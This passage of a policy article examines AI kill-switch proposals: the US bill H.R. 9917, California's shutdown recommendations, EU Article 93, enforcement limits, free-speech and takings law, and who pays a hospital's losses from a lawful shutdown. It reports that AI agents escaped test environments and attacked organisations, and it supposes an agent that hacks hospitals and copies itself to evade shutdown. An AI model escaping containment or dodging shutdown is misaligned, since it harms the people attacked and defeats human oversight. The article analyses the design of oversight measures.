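The invoice company couldn't use this appeal procedure, because the bill offers it only to the company that received the order. A provider might accept a doubtful order to stay on good terms with the government, even if its customers would rather contest it. Customers might be able to sue under other laws, as Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did over the June directive. According to HSF Kramer, Legion alleged that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business.

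A company that broke the bill's general requirements could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold would owe a year's qualifying revenue in 25 days. But a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That seems fair for a fault found in a routine test, but it might also excuse a company whose switch fails in an emergency.

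The bill's only measure for keeping a dependent operation going is to move it to a backup system or an earlier version of the same technology. The department must consider this measure when it writes the rules, but customers would have no right to it. The bill never mentions people resuming the task. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement. That section requires an order to be in proportion to the incident, but doesn't mention the harm that stopping the system might do.

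The bill, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is not law. Bhargava expects some opposition because the switches would be expensive to build, but sees support in both parties. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California, Congress and the European Commission

Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean among recent proposals to require kill switches. They note that some of the proposals would also let officials order a company to use its switch. These powers are separate, so a law could require every provider to have a switch but let the provider decide whether to use it.

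California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has moved from opposing a kill-switch requirement to advocating one. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he vetoed a bill containing such a requirement in 2024. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, he signed an executive order on AI safety. The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how California could require a kill switch, but it didn't create a power to use one.

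The resulting report recommends such a power. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Under the federal bill, the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for a refusal, which would save time if a company was still arguing about what to do.

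California's report proposes cutting the time companies have to report a critical safety incident from the current 15 days to 48 hours. The federal bill allows 15 days, so an emergency order could come two weeks late unless the Secretary heard about the incident some other way. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

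Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is closer to a product recall than an emergency stop, because the Commission may start with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to fix the problem, and the article doesn't require an answer within hours.

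| Power | Who would use it | When it applies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | When officials see a national security risk in an export | Used in June; its reach over AI models is disputed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After one of the listed incidents | Introduced in the House |
| California's proposal | State officials | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | Recommended to legislators |
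| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | When a provider breaks its duties or a model poses a serious systemic risk | In force |

### Orders that stop at the border

In September, the British government refused to create a kill switch. The headline of Hale's report on the decision quotes a warning that even with one, Britain would be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". A British minister could order data centres and network companies in Britain to block a model, but couldn't stop it from running in Texas. Blocking a misbehaving system in Britain might be enough to protect a British hospital if the danger comes from the hospital's own use of the system. It would help much less if an American system were attacking the hospital from abroad.

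The Commission has the same problem, since a provider could withdraw a model from the European market and still offer it elsewhere. The US government is in a stronger position because an order to an American provider can cut off users worldwide. After the June directive, the French politician Bruno Retailleau warned, according to Just Security, that a country which depends on foreign technology can be unplugged overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the directive may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was certainly not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. Both may be right, because an order that isn't aimed at Europe can still cut off a European hospital.

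### Finding someone to give the order to

An order is only useful if officials can lawfully give it to somebody who can carry it out. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity supply laws don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved won't act, the realistic route is a court order, but the system might copy itself elsewhere before a judge rules.

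Colgan and colleagues describe a moderately dangerous system running on computers that officials can identify. In their example, a medium-sized firm's agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. They are not describing a world-ending catastrophe, in which officials might ignore the law.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not help in this case either. The firm is probably too small for the bill to cover, and the model's developer can't obey an order to stop something it doesn't control. The bill's emergency section doesn't let the Secretary give orders to the data centre or the electricity company. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it.

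Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The sponsors of H.R. 9917 cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. But a voter who wants OpenAI to be able to stop its own model may not want a cabinet secretary to be able to stop it over the company's objection.

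Models whose weights are already public are a harder problem, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. When the department updates the definitions, the bill requires it to consider how a company releases its weights, but this doesn't solve the problem. Applying the shutdown requirement to downloaded copies would in effect ban developers from releasing weights, because none that did could comply, and it still wouldn't stop the copies people already have. If the department exempted these models instead, the law would leave out the ones that are hardest to stop.

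### Speech and property

A provider could also argue that an order violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, because a general shutdown of a chatbot stops people from using it to write letters and political speeches as well as to plan attacks. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. But courts also allow some restrictions on speech for national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market.

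Neither case involves an out-of-control AI model. A court would probably be more sympathetic to an order that disabled one dangerous capability for a week than to one that shut down an entire chatbot indefinitely. The bill's proportionality requirement could therefore help the government defend its orders as well as protect companies from excessive ones.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A provider might claim that a shutdown takes its model, but that claim would be hard to win if the shutdown was temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation. Courts have to weigh the circumstances, including the economic loss and the reason for the restriction. An order to destroy a model's weights would raise a much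 more serious claim than a week-long shutdown.

### Who pays for a lawful interruption?

Suppose a hospital pays an AI provider $20,000 a month for a system that schedules operations. After an incident at another customer, the government lawfully orders the provider to shut the system down for two weeks, and the provider obeys. The hospital did nothing wrong, but it spends $300,000 on overtime and loses income from postponed operations.

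The hospital will first consider claiming from the provider. But many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that can't perform because of an event beyond its control. These clauses often mention government orders, and American contract law can excuse the provider even without one. The hospital might get back two weeks of fees, about $10,000.

The hospital could argue that the event was not beyond the provider's control, because better safeguards would have prevented it. Even if the hospital won, it might not recover all its losses. Contracts for online services often exclude lost income and limit damages to a year's fees, in this case $240,000, so the hospital would have to cover at least $60,000 of the overtime itself. Bhargava recommends allocating liability for harm from AI by contract, because the cause can be very hard to establish when the provider's model, the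 customer's data and both companies' procedures all contributed. But a small hospital may have little power to change a large provider's standard terms.

A claim against the government looks even less promising. In 1917, US officials requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for the following year, so a customer, Omnia, lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. The hospital's position is similar. Federal law also generally protects the government from damages claims over officials' policy decisions, even poor ones.

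The provider's excuse does not automatically protect the hospital from claims by its own patients. If someone is harmed because the hospital had no other way to schedule urgent operations, the hospital may have to explain why it had no backup. After June 2026, it will be harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a sudden shutdown. HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their vendor contracts and contingency plans for this risk.

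H.R. 9917 has no provision on compensating customers or on whether a provider that obeys an order is immune from their claims. An earlier law, the Defense Production Act, lets the government direct private industry for national defence and protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with its orders. A similar clause in the AI bill would make providers less hesitant to obey, but it would leave more of the loss with hospitals and businesses.

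If the government compensated customers for every interruption, a hospital would have less reason to spend money on a fallback. If it paid nothing, officials could order a shutdown without considering much of what it would cost customers. Similarly, a company that ignores its suppliers' losses may leave a faulty agent running too long. As a compromise, the government could pay part of the emergency costs of essential services that had already tested a way to work without the AI system.
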